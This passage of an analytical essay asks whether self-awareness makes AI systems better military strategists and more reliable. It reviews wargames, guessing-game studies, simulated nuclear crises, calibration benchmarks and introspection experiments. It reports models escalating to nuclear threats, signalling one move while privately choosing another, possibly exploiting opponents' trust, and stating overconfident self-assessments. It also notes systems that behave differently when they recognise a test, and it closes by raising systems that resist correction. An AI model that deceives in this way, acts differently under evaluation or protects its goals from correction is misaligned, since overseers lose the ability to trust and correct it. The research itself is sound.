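Shadarevian and colleagues also had another model score 9,778 samples of the players' written reasoning. Reasoning about private cards and about later stages of play was associated with higher winnings in the games that called for it, but reasoning about the opponent was not. Giving the models the opponent's strategy in writing raised their winnings by about 0.7 chips per game, so they could use such knowledge when they had it. GENSTRAT didn't measure whether a model represented its own policy, so it provides less evidence about self-models than the three specialised programs do. Skill at unfamiliar games did carry over to other kinds, as the ranking of models was almost the same on six further games, which included a board game, a market and a negotiation. An earlier test, gg-bench (2025), used games that language models had written and scored players against an agent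 trained by self-play.

### The objection that war is not a game

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI cannot reliably help human commanders understand a strategic situation, let alone replace them. He draws on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used "genius" to mean a commander's ability to judge well amid war's confusion and chance, and on the American strategist John Boyd, who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson thinks machines lack orientation, which for Boyd is the picture of the world that people form from their heritage, culture, experience and present circumstances. This picture shapes what they notice as well as what they do.

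In a shorter version for the think tank CSIS, Johnson contrasts war with two contests in which AI systems had done well, StarCraft II and the simulated air-combat contest AlphaDogfight. "War is not a game", he writes, because an enemy will try to change the rules or invent new ones. Machine learning does badly where data are scarce. His main example is nuclear war, for which a system would have to learn from simulations. People can cope with novelty through abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation) and "introspection (or 'metacognition')". Commanders also face political and moral questions, such as when to sue for peace.

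Johnson is wrong to describe such games as static environments without feedback. Clausewitz's remark that war directs the will at something that reacts also applies to poker, where a player who always bluffs will soon get called. But Johnson is right that the rules of these games are fixed. Pluribus and DeepNash became strong by playing themselves under the exact rules they would later face, and nobody can write a simulator that contains every move a real enemy might invent. GENSTRAT weakens this objection a little, because its models handled rules that were new to them, but they received those rules in writing and the rules stayed the same during play.

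The objection also gives little support to the claim that strategists need self-awareness. Boyd's orientation is mainly an understanding of the world, like the "nurtured consciousness" of James and Brahimi. Metacognition is the only item on Johnson's list that is a form of self-awareness, and it could plausibly help a commander notice that a situation is unlike anything they have experienced. Johnson doesn't test whether commanders with more of it do better, or whether a machine without it must fail.

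### What went wrong at the Army War College

Some evidence comes from wargames at the US Army War College, where officers used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes three weaknesses exposed by a week-long game in May 2025. Donovan guessed figures such as movement times instead of calculating them. It reasoned poorly about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It also couldn't recall earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory. These faults remained because the programme that paid for the licences had no way to fund improvements.

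None of these is mainly a failure of self-awareness. A calculator gets movement times right without any self-model. Organisers of a wargame described in Small Wars Journal gave their language model a map graphic with grid references to compensate for its weak geography. A stored record of earlier work would help with memory, and an ordinary log file could hold it, even though the record would be partly about the system itself. Self-awareness matters more after the calculation failed, when a system with good metacognition might have warned the officers that its movement times were guesses. A designer could also avoid the problem by sending every calculation to separate software.

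*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025. In at least one of them, the AI system Donovan ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a game about the Pacific, Donovan proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the problem after thirty minutes, but one member still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the delay. The team would have lost less time if Donovan had checked the resources or if they had been more sceptical of its plan.

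In the other exercise, students had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan considered Taiwan, which the scenario didn't mention. An instructor who had seen earlier groups do the exercise noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that machines cannot reason abductively, but if the omission proves that, it proves the same about the students. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence from the two exercises "anecdotal and experiential", and GPT-4o is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A more favourable article in Small Wars Journal (2026) credits AI with speeding up work in a November 2025 wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College and helping inexperienced planners apply doctrine.

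The trials therefore show that an assistant can be poor at military planning for ordinary reasons, and they don't weaken the evidence from the games. Pluribus, DeepNash and Cicero played at or above expert level with self-models limited to their own policy, the information they had revealed or their next move. Each played a game with fixed rules and a clear score, and had as much practice as its designers could provide. Some military problems, such as where to place an air-defence battery against a known type of drone, may be similar enough for the same methods to work. Sandholm has founded companies that might offer Pluribus's methods to military clients, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. Planning a whole campaign is too different from these games, because nobody can list all the enemy's options or fight the campaign a million times for practice.

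## Do language models that reason about themselves make better strategists?

Unlike Pluribus, DeepNash and Cicero, a language model can describe itself. A researcher can also tell it that its opponents resemble it, or ask how good it thinks its forecasts are. Two studies use such prompts to look for a link between self-awareness and strategy. One is Kim's AI Self-Awareness Index, which infers self-awareness from the numbers that models choose in a guessing game. The other is a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which models had to assess themselves before every move.

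### The AI Self-Awareness Index

In October 2025 Kim had 28 models play the two-thirds guessing game. Thirteen of the models came from OpenAI, ten from Anthropic and five from Google. Kim used three prompts, which differed only in whether they described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials.

Kim classed 21 of the 28 models as self-aware. Their median guess was 20 against humans, 0 against other AIs and 0 against AIs like themselves. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, typically dropped to 0 as soon as the opponents were AIs of either kind, while the other nine lowered their guesses gradually. The seven models not classed as self-aware were mostly older or smaller. Kim concludes that self-awareness emerges as models advance, and that self-aware models rank themselves as the most rational players,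 followed by other AIs and then humans. Kim limits this claim to behaviour and sets consciousness aside.

These are the median guesses of five of the models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" | Self-aware, according to Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 | No |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
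| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 | No |

To pass, a model had to guess significantly lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against AIs like itself than against AIs in general. It could therefore pass without reacting to the words "like you". For example, a program that answers 20 when the prompt mentions humans and 0 otherwise would pass, although it contains no information about itself.

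Kim notes that a gap between a model's responses to human and AI opponents may reflect "a general stereotype" that AIs are more rational, and that only a further change for AIs "like you" would point to self-modelling. But Kim classifies models as self-aware by the first gap, and the second is much smaller. Twelve of the 21 self-aware models had a median of 0 for both kinds of AI. Kim writes that only eight of the 21 had a different median when told that their opponents were like them, though the paper's results table shows nine. The change in averages was more consistent, with a fall for 20 of the 21, but Kim puts the mean shift at 1.15 points, compared with more than 15 between humans and AIs.

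That small shift may not come from self-modelling either. "Other AI models" could include very crude programs, while "AI models like you" suggests modern chatbots, which are more likely to know the game. A better experiment would also tell GPT-5 that its opponents were like Claude. If its guesses fell by the same amount, "like you" would be serving as a description of strong opponents. A low guess also shows only that a model expects its opponents to guess low, not that it ranks itself highest.

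A model that models itself accurately might not guess 0. If it faced exact copies that always chose the same number as it did, everyone would tie whatever the number was, so a player who reasoned as in the twin prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to prefer 0 to 15. Kim describes Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's self-reference as broken because its guess rose from 3 to 15 when the opponents were "like you". Yet that phrase shifted its median more than it shifted the median of any model that passed.

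The failures are equally hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-nano typically guessed 0 against everyone, which is the Nash equilibrium, and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed 22 against everyone, which is a sensible guess against people. Both ignored the description of their opponents. That is a weakness in a strategist, but it is little evidence of whether either model knows what it is.

Kim did not score the guesses, so the study does not show whether the self-aware models would have won more often. The published averages can be roughly compared with Nagel's first rounds, where the winning number was about 25. A model that guesses 20 therefore treats people as reasoning slightly further than her subjects did. This seems inconsistent with Kim's claim that the models have "strong priors about human inferiority".

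The 28 models' guesses against "other AI models" averaged about 8.6, so the best guess would have been about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose median guess was 5, would have come closer than the twelve models that typically guessed 0. Zero would be a good guess if all the opponents were as strong as GPT-5, but the prompt didn't say they were.

Kim acknowledges that the index relies on a single game, that models already at 0 cannot go lower for opponents like themselves, and that different wording might change the results.

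### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in a much richer contest. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. State Alpha has more warheads and better technology, and State Beta has the larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

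Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The software gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 that the models couldn't see. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points ended the game.

In the reflection stage of each turn, the model judged whether its opponent was honest and rated its own ability to forecast, judge credibility and reason about its own reasoning. It then forecast the opponent's next move and stated its confidence and the risk that it was misreading the situation. Finally, it publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. It also had to explain how the action fitted its forecast. The software passed the text from each stage to the next, so the model's input included its self-assessment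 when it chose an action.

The win counts below leave out the games that models played against themselves, but the forecast errors include them. The forecast error is the average distance between the predicted and actual move, in points on the hidden scale.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 85 |
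| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 149 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, its median peak escalation level was 175, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, its median peak was 900, in the range of threats to destroy cities.

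The better forecasters won more games overall, but with only three models the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The errors are also hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. A formal protest is worth 3 points and a full-scale conventional assault 80, while neighbouring nuclear options can be 150 points apart. An error of 77 points could be less than one nuclear step, or it could be the whole difference between a protest and a conventional assault. The direction of the errors is more informative. GPT-5.2's opponents were on average 43 points more aggressive than it predicted and Gemini's were 55 points less aggressive, while Claude's errors nearly cancelled out.

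### Self-criticism that did not change the decision

The models often wrote perceptively about their own weaknesses. Playing against a copy of itself, Claude noted that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn threatened nuclear attacks on the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could calibrate its uncertainty but had "not translated that into improved predictive performance", then carried on with the behaviour it had criticised. In a deadline game, GPT-5.2 warned that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait".

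Payne argues that self-awareness gave Claude licence to take risks and kept GPT-5.2 from acting until a deadline forced it to. The quotations are good evidence that a model can state a fault and then repeat it, but they can't show what the self-assessment caused. Payne required a self-assessment on every turn and ran no games without one, so there is no way to tell whether Claude would otherwise have made the same threat, a milder one or a worse one. He calls the models' strategic assessments "unprompted", but his appendix lists self-assessment among the things each model had to produce.

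Some of the self-descriptions also fit the character the model was playing. The briefing for State Alpha's leader mentions an "intellectual approach to strategy", and Claude later said that its "intellectual approach" might make it overconfident. The briefing for State Beta's leader calls him unpredictable and describes his style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini then applied to itself. A model could describe its character accurately without any self-knowledge. Payne points out that each model kept its distinctive style whichever side it played, which is good evidence that the models differ but not that they know how they differ. GPT-5.2's remark about its forecasts is a better candidate for metacognition because it concerns the model's own performance, though the model could have inferred the problem from the history of the game.

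A more direct test would be whether a model's forecasts were better on the turns when it rated its forecasting highly. Payne collected the ratings and says they allow this kind of comparison, but he illustrates metacognition with quotations instead. He has published his code and results, so others could run the test.

The self-model most clearly connected to winning was a narrower one, of how the player's policy would look to its opponent. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels it went beyond its announcement in 60% to 70% of cases. Its opponents did not adjust, even though they could see its signals and actions from the previous five turns. Payne says Claude was deliberately building trust to exploit it. In the passage he cites as Claude's acknowledgement of this, Claude explains why it escalated but doesn't mention trust, so the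 pattern may not have been planned.

GPT-5.2 benefited from its reputation in a similar way. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. GPT-5.2 could have gained from this surprise without being aware of its reputation for restraint.

### Rules that favoured escalation

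A win in Payne's game is an imperfect measure of good strategy because the more escalatory side usually gained territory. A model could judge the danger of nuclear war correctly, hold back and lose. The deadline games also differed in their scenarios as well as their deadlines. In one scenario the models read that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

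There were also few games, so Claude's 8 wins in 12 are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 90%. GPT-5.2's reversal is harder to attribute to luck. If its six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, all six would have landed in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. Even if luck wasn't the cause, either the deadlines or the wording of the scenarios could have been.

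Accidents distorted the results further. Once a model reached the nuclear part of the scale, the software sometimes replaced its choice with an action one to three steps more escalatory, never a milder one. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from this rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one of those games and a final warning in the other, so only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

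The accident rule matters even more for the question of self-awareness, because the chance that an accident would change a model's order depended on what the model had said about its own judgement. The chance was 5% if the model had stated a low risk of miscalculation and 15% if it had stated a high one. The rule therefore mixes the effect of stating a high risk with the effect of having more accidents, which could help the model as well as hurt it because escalation often gained territory.

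The study's best-known figure, 95%, also needs careful reading, because it is sound for mutual nuclear signalling but not for actual nuclear use. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Later in the paper he gives the same percentage for tactical nuclear use, but he counts any action worth 450 points or more, including the threats at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signalling in its headline and later quotes Payne on tactical use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75%.

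Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept such games as evidence about language models but not about how people would behave in a crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalated because, they argue, writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat. This fits Payne's finding that no model chose any of the eight concessions offered. The training texts may also explain some of the models' self-criticism, since histories of real crises include many leaders who voiced doubts and then pressed on.

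### Newer models and simpler tests

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. The models included GPT-5.2 and two that are newer than the versions Payne used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. The models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. These rates are far lower than Payne's tournament might suggest, but the test is not a replication, because each question stood alone, with no opponent to beat or territory to lose.

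The benchmark gives a reason to distrust single games. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If answers to a single question vary this much, a 20-turn crisis could easily end differently when played again. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, whereas Payne found Gemini 3 Flash the most erratic of his three. A model's behavior in one kind of test may not predict its behavior in another, or the behavior of other models from the same company.

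Pressure also had a smaller effect in the benchmark. When the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's share of nuclear answers rose by 4.2 percentage points. Payne's deadlines shifted the model in the same direction, but much more.

More reasoning does not seem to guarantee more caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which enhanced reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour. This is only indirect evidence about self-awareness, because a model can reason at length about missiles and territory without considering its own judgement.

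*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has a design that would suit the question better, because it varies only one factor, the language. In its scenario, two fictional nations compete for a resource called oranium, and only one has nuclear weapons. Every model receives the same account of nine earlier rounds and then picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Since everything else was the same, the language must have made the difference. Neither Kim nor Payne isolated self-reflection in this way.

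### An experiment that could answer the question

Researchers could take a position from a game like Payne's and ask a model for its next move many times, with the same history each time. In some runs the model would first assess its own forecasting record and biases, and in others it would not. If it chose better moves after assessing itself, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because it would also have written more before choosing. A third set of runs should therefore have the model write an equally long assessment of its opponent.

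A fourth set of runs should test whether the accuracy of the self-assessment matters. The model could receive a false description of its record, for example that it overestimates aggression when it actually underestimates it. If true and false descriptions improved its play equally, the benefit would come from a general prompt to be careful. Self-knowledge would explain the improvement only if accurate descriptions helped more than false ones and more than extra thought about the opponent.

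The experiment would need a game in which researchers can tell good play from bad. The card games in GENSTRAT, many of which have known equilibria, would be suitable if models played long matches against an opponent that learns. A player that knows its own habits has more to gain in such matches than in a single deal. If self-reflection helped just as much in single deals, the benefit would probably come from something other than knowing those habits.

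Testing this would also take far more than 21 games. If self-reflection raised a model's win rate from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 games with it and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would have to compare each model with itself, with and without self-reflection, because newer models tend to be better at many things at once. Even if models that ranked higher on Kim's index won more games, that would not show that self-awareness was the reason.

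Even a well-run experiment of this kind would test only written self-reflection. A model that writes nothing about itself may still use an internal representation of its own habits when it chooses a move. To find out, researchers would have to locate that representation, disrupt it, and check whether the model played worse against learning opponents but did just as well on tasks that don't depend on the representation.

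## Does knowing its own limits make a system more reliable?

Self-knowledge might make a military system more reliable even if it doesn't improve the system's strategy. Every classifier and planner makes mistakes, and a system that can detect when it is probably wrong can pass the decision to a person. This requires metacognition, and it works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

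### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the vehicles it labels with 70% confidence, it should label about 70% correctly. A system discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

A system's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. A system that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an officer find its mistakes. If it instead stated 99% for every right answer and 97% for every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but the officer could find every mistake by checking the answers given with 97% confidence.

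In an invented example, software classifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. Analysts have time to review the 200 classifications with the lowest confidence, and they are right 95% of the time. If the software discriminates well, those 200 might include 80 of its errors. The analysts get 10 of the 200 wrong and never see the other 20 errors, so 30 remain. If the software's confidence is uninformative, the 200 include only 20 errors, as a random selection would. The analysts again get 10 wrong but never see the other 80 errors, so 90 remain.

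With good discrimination, reviewing 200 cases is even better than reviewing all 1,000, which would leave 50 errors. This assumes the analysts do as well on the hard cases as on the easy ones. If they were right about only 80% of the hard cases, 60 errors would remain. If they were right about fewer than 60%, their review would add errors, because the software is already right about 120 of the 200.

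Calibration matters when someone acts on a system's stated confidence. Suppose a commander thinks one wrong strike cancels out nine correct ones, and so requires at least 90% confidence. If the system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90%, three in ten of the strikes at that level hit the wrong target instead of one in ten. An engineer who has measured this gap can correct the reported figures, but the correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones that were given the same confidence.

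A system also can't hand over a decision unless someone is available to receive it. A drone that has lost contact with its operators, like the Ukrainian quadcopters described earlier, can only hold its fire or fly home when its confidence is low.

### Machines that estimate their own competence

The Pentagon has funded research on this idea. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a programme to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to human teammates. Its manager, Jiangying Zhou, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy in those conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

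The second car's short record matters less than it may seem. If it was right in 98 of 99 cases, its true accuracy is probably above 94%, which is still higher than the first car's. The passenger has more reason to worry about whether tonight's rain resembles the rain in which the car was right 99% of the time. CAML was meant to help with this as well. DARPA's *CAML*, a summary of the programme, says the systems would know the conditions in which they learned their abilities and the situations in which their strategies apply. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported plans for demonstrations on military platforms. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but its summary gives no results.

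In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson showed more concretely how a self-model can help a robot. Their four-legged machine started with no description of how its body fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models of itself to explain the readings. It then made the movement on which the models' predictions differed most, and revised the models. After 16 cycles, it used the best model to work out how to walk. When part of a leg came off, it repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter and worked out a new gait.

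Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of trial movements to recover from damage. A planetary rover can't safely make that many, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The same would be true of a damaged military robot under fire.

The robot couldn't compare its self-model with its real body, but it had some information about when the self-model was poor, because its candidate models tended to disagree more when errors were larger. Across 30 runs, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was a modest 0.43. But the designers had limited what the robot could discover. After the damage, it could revise the size of the limbs in its self-model but not the way they were connected.

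### How well language models judge their own answers

Some language models now estimate their chances of being right about as well as a person does, at least on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875.

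Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A single human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and honestly reporting 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Newer or more accurate models did not always score better. Answering more questions correctly also improves the Brier score, so it isn't a pure measure of self-knowledge.

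Models do worse on harder tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. In one set, LifeEval, a model received a person's sex and current age, guessed their age at death, and stated the probability that its guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. The researchers could compute the true probability from American life tables, and they made the task harder by narrowing the range.

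In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 geometry conjectures, each of which it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing those that were unclear or already solved left 87.

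| Study and task | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, all question sets | 88% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues, age at death within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Michael and colleagues, age at death within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Kaddour and colleagues, some of the agents | 77% | 22% |
| Khaitan and colleagues, unsolved conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

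The last row probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because anyone who picks the problems that look most solvable will tend to pick ones whose difficulty they have underestimated. A planner that nominates its own targets would tend to make the same mistake, so its confidence in those targets needs to be checked separately.

The model's discrimination was better than its calibration. Khaitan and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.714, although with only nine successes the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems for which its confidence was 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

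An AUROC of 0.714 would help the analysts in the vehicle example, but less than they might hope. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the 200 least confident classifications would include about 44 of the 100 errors. After review, 66 errors would remain, compared with 30 if the scores separated right from wrong answers well and 90 if they didn't separate them at all.

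Better models may not close this gap by themselves. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, though most could predict their successes better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, except among Claude models.

Some of the overconfidence comes from post-training, the process by which companies turn a pretrained network into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training. On average, it raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The researchers also showed the models identical answers, presented either as the model's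 own or as a user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

This suggests that confidence estimates could easily be improved by presenting the model's answer as someone else's before asking how confident it is. Kaddour and colleagues got their best calibration similarly, by telling the agent to look for bugs in the work. Letting the agent see its finished work did not reliably help, and estimates made before the task tended to better distinguish successes from failures. A military system could run such a check automatically, so the operator would not have to remember it.

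### What models can report about their internal states

A model can estimate its chances of answering correctly from the difficulty of the question, without any access to its own internal state. To test for such access, Lindsey altered the internal state of Claude models and asked whether they noticed. He recorded a model's activations (the numbers its units produce) when it was asked to describe a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern associated with dust. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

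A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word for it, and then named it correctly. With 50 words and the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

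In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model called the word intentional. The model was apparently using its earlier internal state, which is a form of introspection. But anyone able to tamper with that state could make a system claim it had intended an action it never chose.

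A model that detects a change in its own processing may still learn little about what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen and Llama. At the most favourable points in the network, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials and Llama in 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any point. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. At one setting, injection also led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

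*Latent Introspection* (2026) found more information about content in a smaller Qwen model by examining the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These probabilities carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. But injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to mention it, so this information may not come from introspection.

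In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even after instructions on how to tell prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect something unusual without recognising that their internal state has been altered.

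A planner that reports something unusual could be useful to a commander even if it can't identify the cause, because the report can trigger a review. The operator would then have to check both the incoming data and the system itself, since the warning wouldn't distinguish strange intelligence reports from tampering. If the warning came only a fifth or even half of the times it should, it would miss too much to be the only safeguard.

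Training can improve these abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another team's model that learned to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. Detecting and naming injections is still an artificial task, and a system that can predict its own behaviour is closer to what a commander needs. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. The models' predictions about themselves also adapted when researchers changed their behaviour.

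### Unfamiliar conditions

The main objection to relying on self-assessment is that it may fail in the conditions where a commander most needs it. A system learns to estimate its confidence from past cases, and its estimates may become inaccurate when the enemy, the terrain or the weather changes. The LifeEval results seem to support this, since the models were most overconfident on the hardest questions.

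On LifeEval, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for the five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. But the wording of a LifeEval question shows how difficult it is, since guessing an age at death to within one year is plainly harder than guessing it to within 20. A tank disguised as a lorry gives no such indication of difficulty, so a system could do well on LifeEval and still misidentify the tank with high confidence.

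An enemy can also look for such cases. In the vehicle example with good discrimination, 80 of the errors were among the 200 least confident classifications. Suppose the enemy finds a type of decoy that the software confidently misclassifies, so that 50 of those errors move out of the group that analysts review. The software still makes 100 errors, but 80 remain after review instead of 30. Tests on the old vehicles would not have revealed the problem.

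Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. After failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions about which tasks to attempt, but others did not. A planner in the field might not get that feedback if nobody can confirm what a strike hit.

A partial remedy is to compare current conditions with those in the training records, as CAML's designers intended. Ordinary software could warn that a detector has never operated in snow, even if the detector reports 99% confidence. This works for conditions that someone thought to record, such as light and weather, but it would not reveal a new kind of decoy.

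### Stated doubt and a commander's trust

Even when a system's confidence is accurate, it has to be expressed in a form the commander can use. Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, argue in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that the most creative advice from future military AI will also be the hardest to understand. Commanders would then have to act on plans they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who acts on such plans. Asking the system to explain itself may not help, because it can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the plan.

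The same problem applies to statements of doubt. A warning such as "I may be underestimating the enemy's air defences" makes a planner seem careful, so an officer may trust its confident statements more. But the warning is useful only if it appears more often when the planner is actually underestimating them. The simulated nuclear crises showed that a model can describe its own bias without changing its behaviour. Hill and Blair offer an argument, not an experiment, so it is uncertain how much such language would sway real officers. They also cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations, so too little trust is a danger as well.

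They propose comparing several AI systems that different teams have developed independently, which doesn't require any of the systems to know its own limits. If the systems agree, their recommendation goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate. Artillery crews similarly fire only if separately calculated firing solutions agree.

The value of agreement between systems depends on how independent they are. If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, both could be wrong in 10% of cases, and they would agree every time. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent.

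Commanders can also judge a system's stated confidence by checking how often it has been right. They would need about 60 identifications made at 95% confidence, with known outcomes, to tell whether such identifications are right 95% of the time or only 85%. In war the outcome is often unknown, but analysts could mix in images of vehicles they have already identified. The resulting record would be a good guide only if the system handled those images like real ones, and a system that can recognise a test might not do so.

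## Does self-awareness make a system harder to correct or shut down?

People correct a system based on what they see it do, so one that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be hard to correct. Some researchers argue that a system that knows enough about itself could deliberately protect its goals from people who want to change them.

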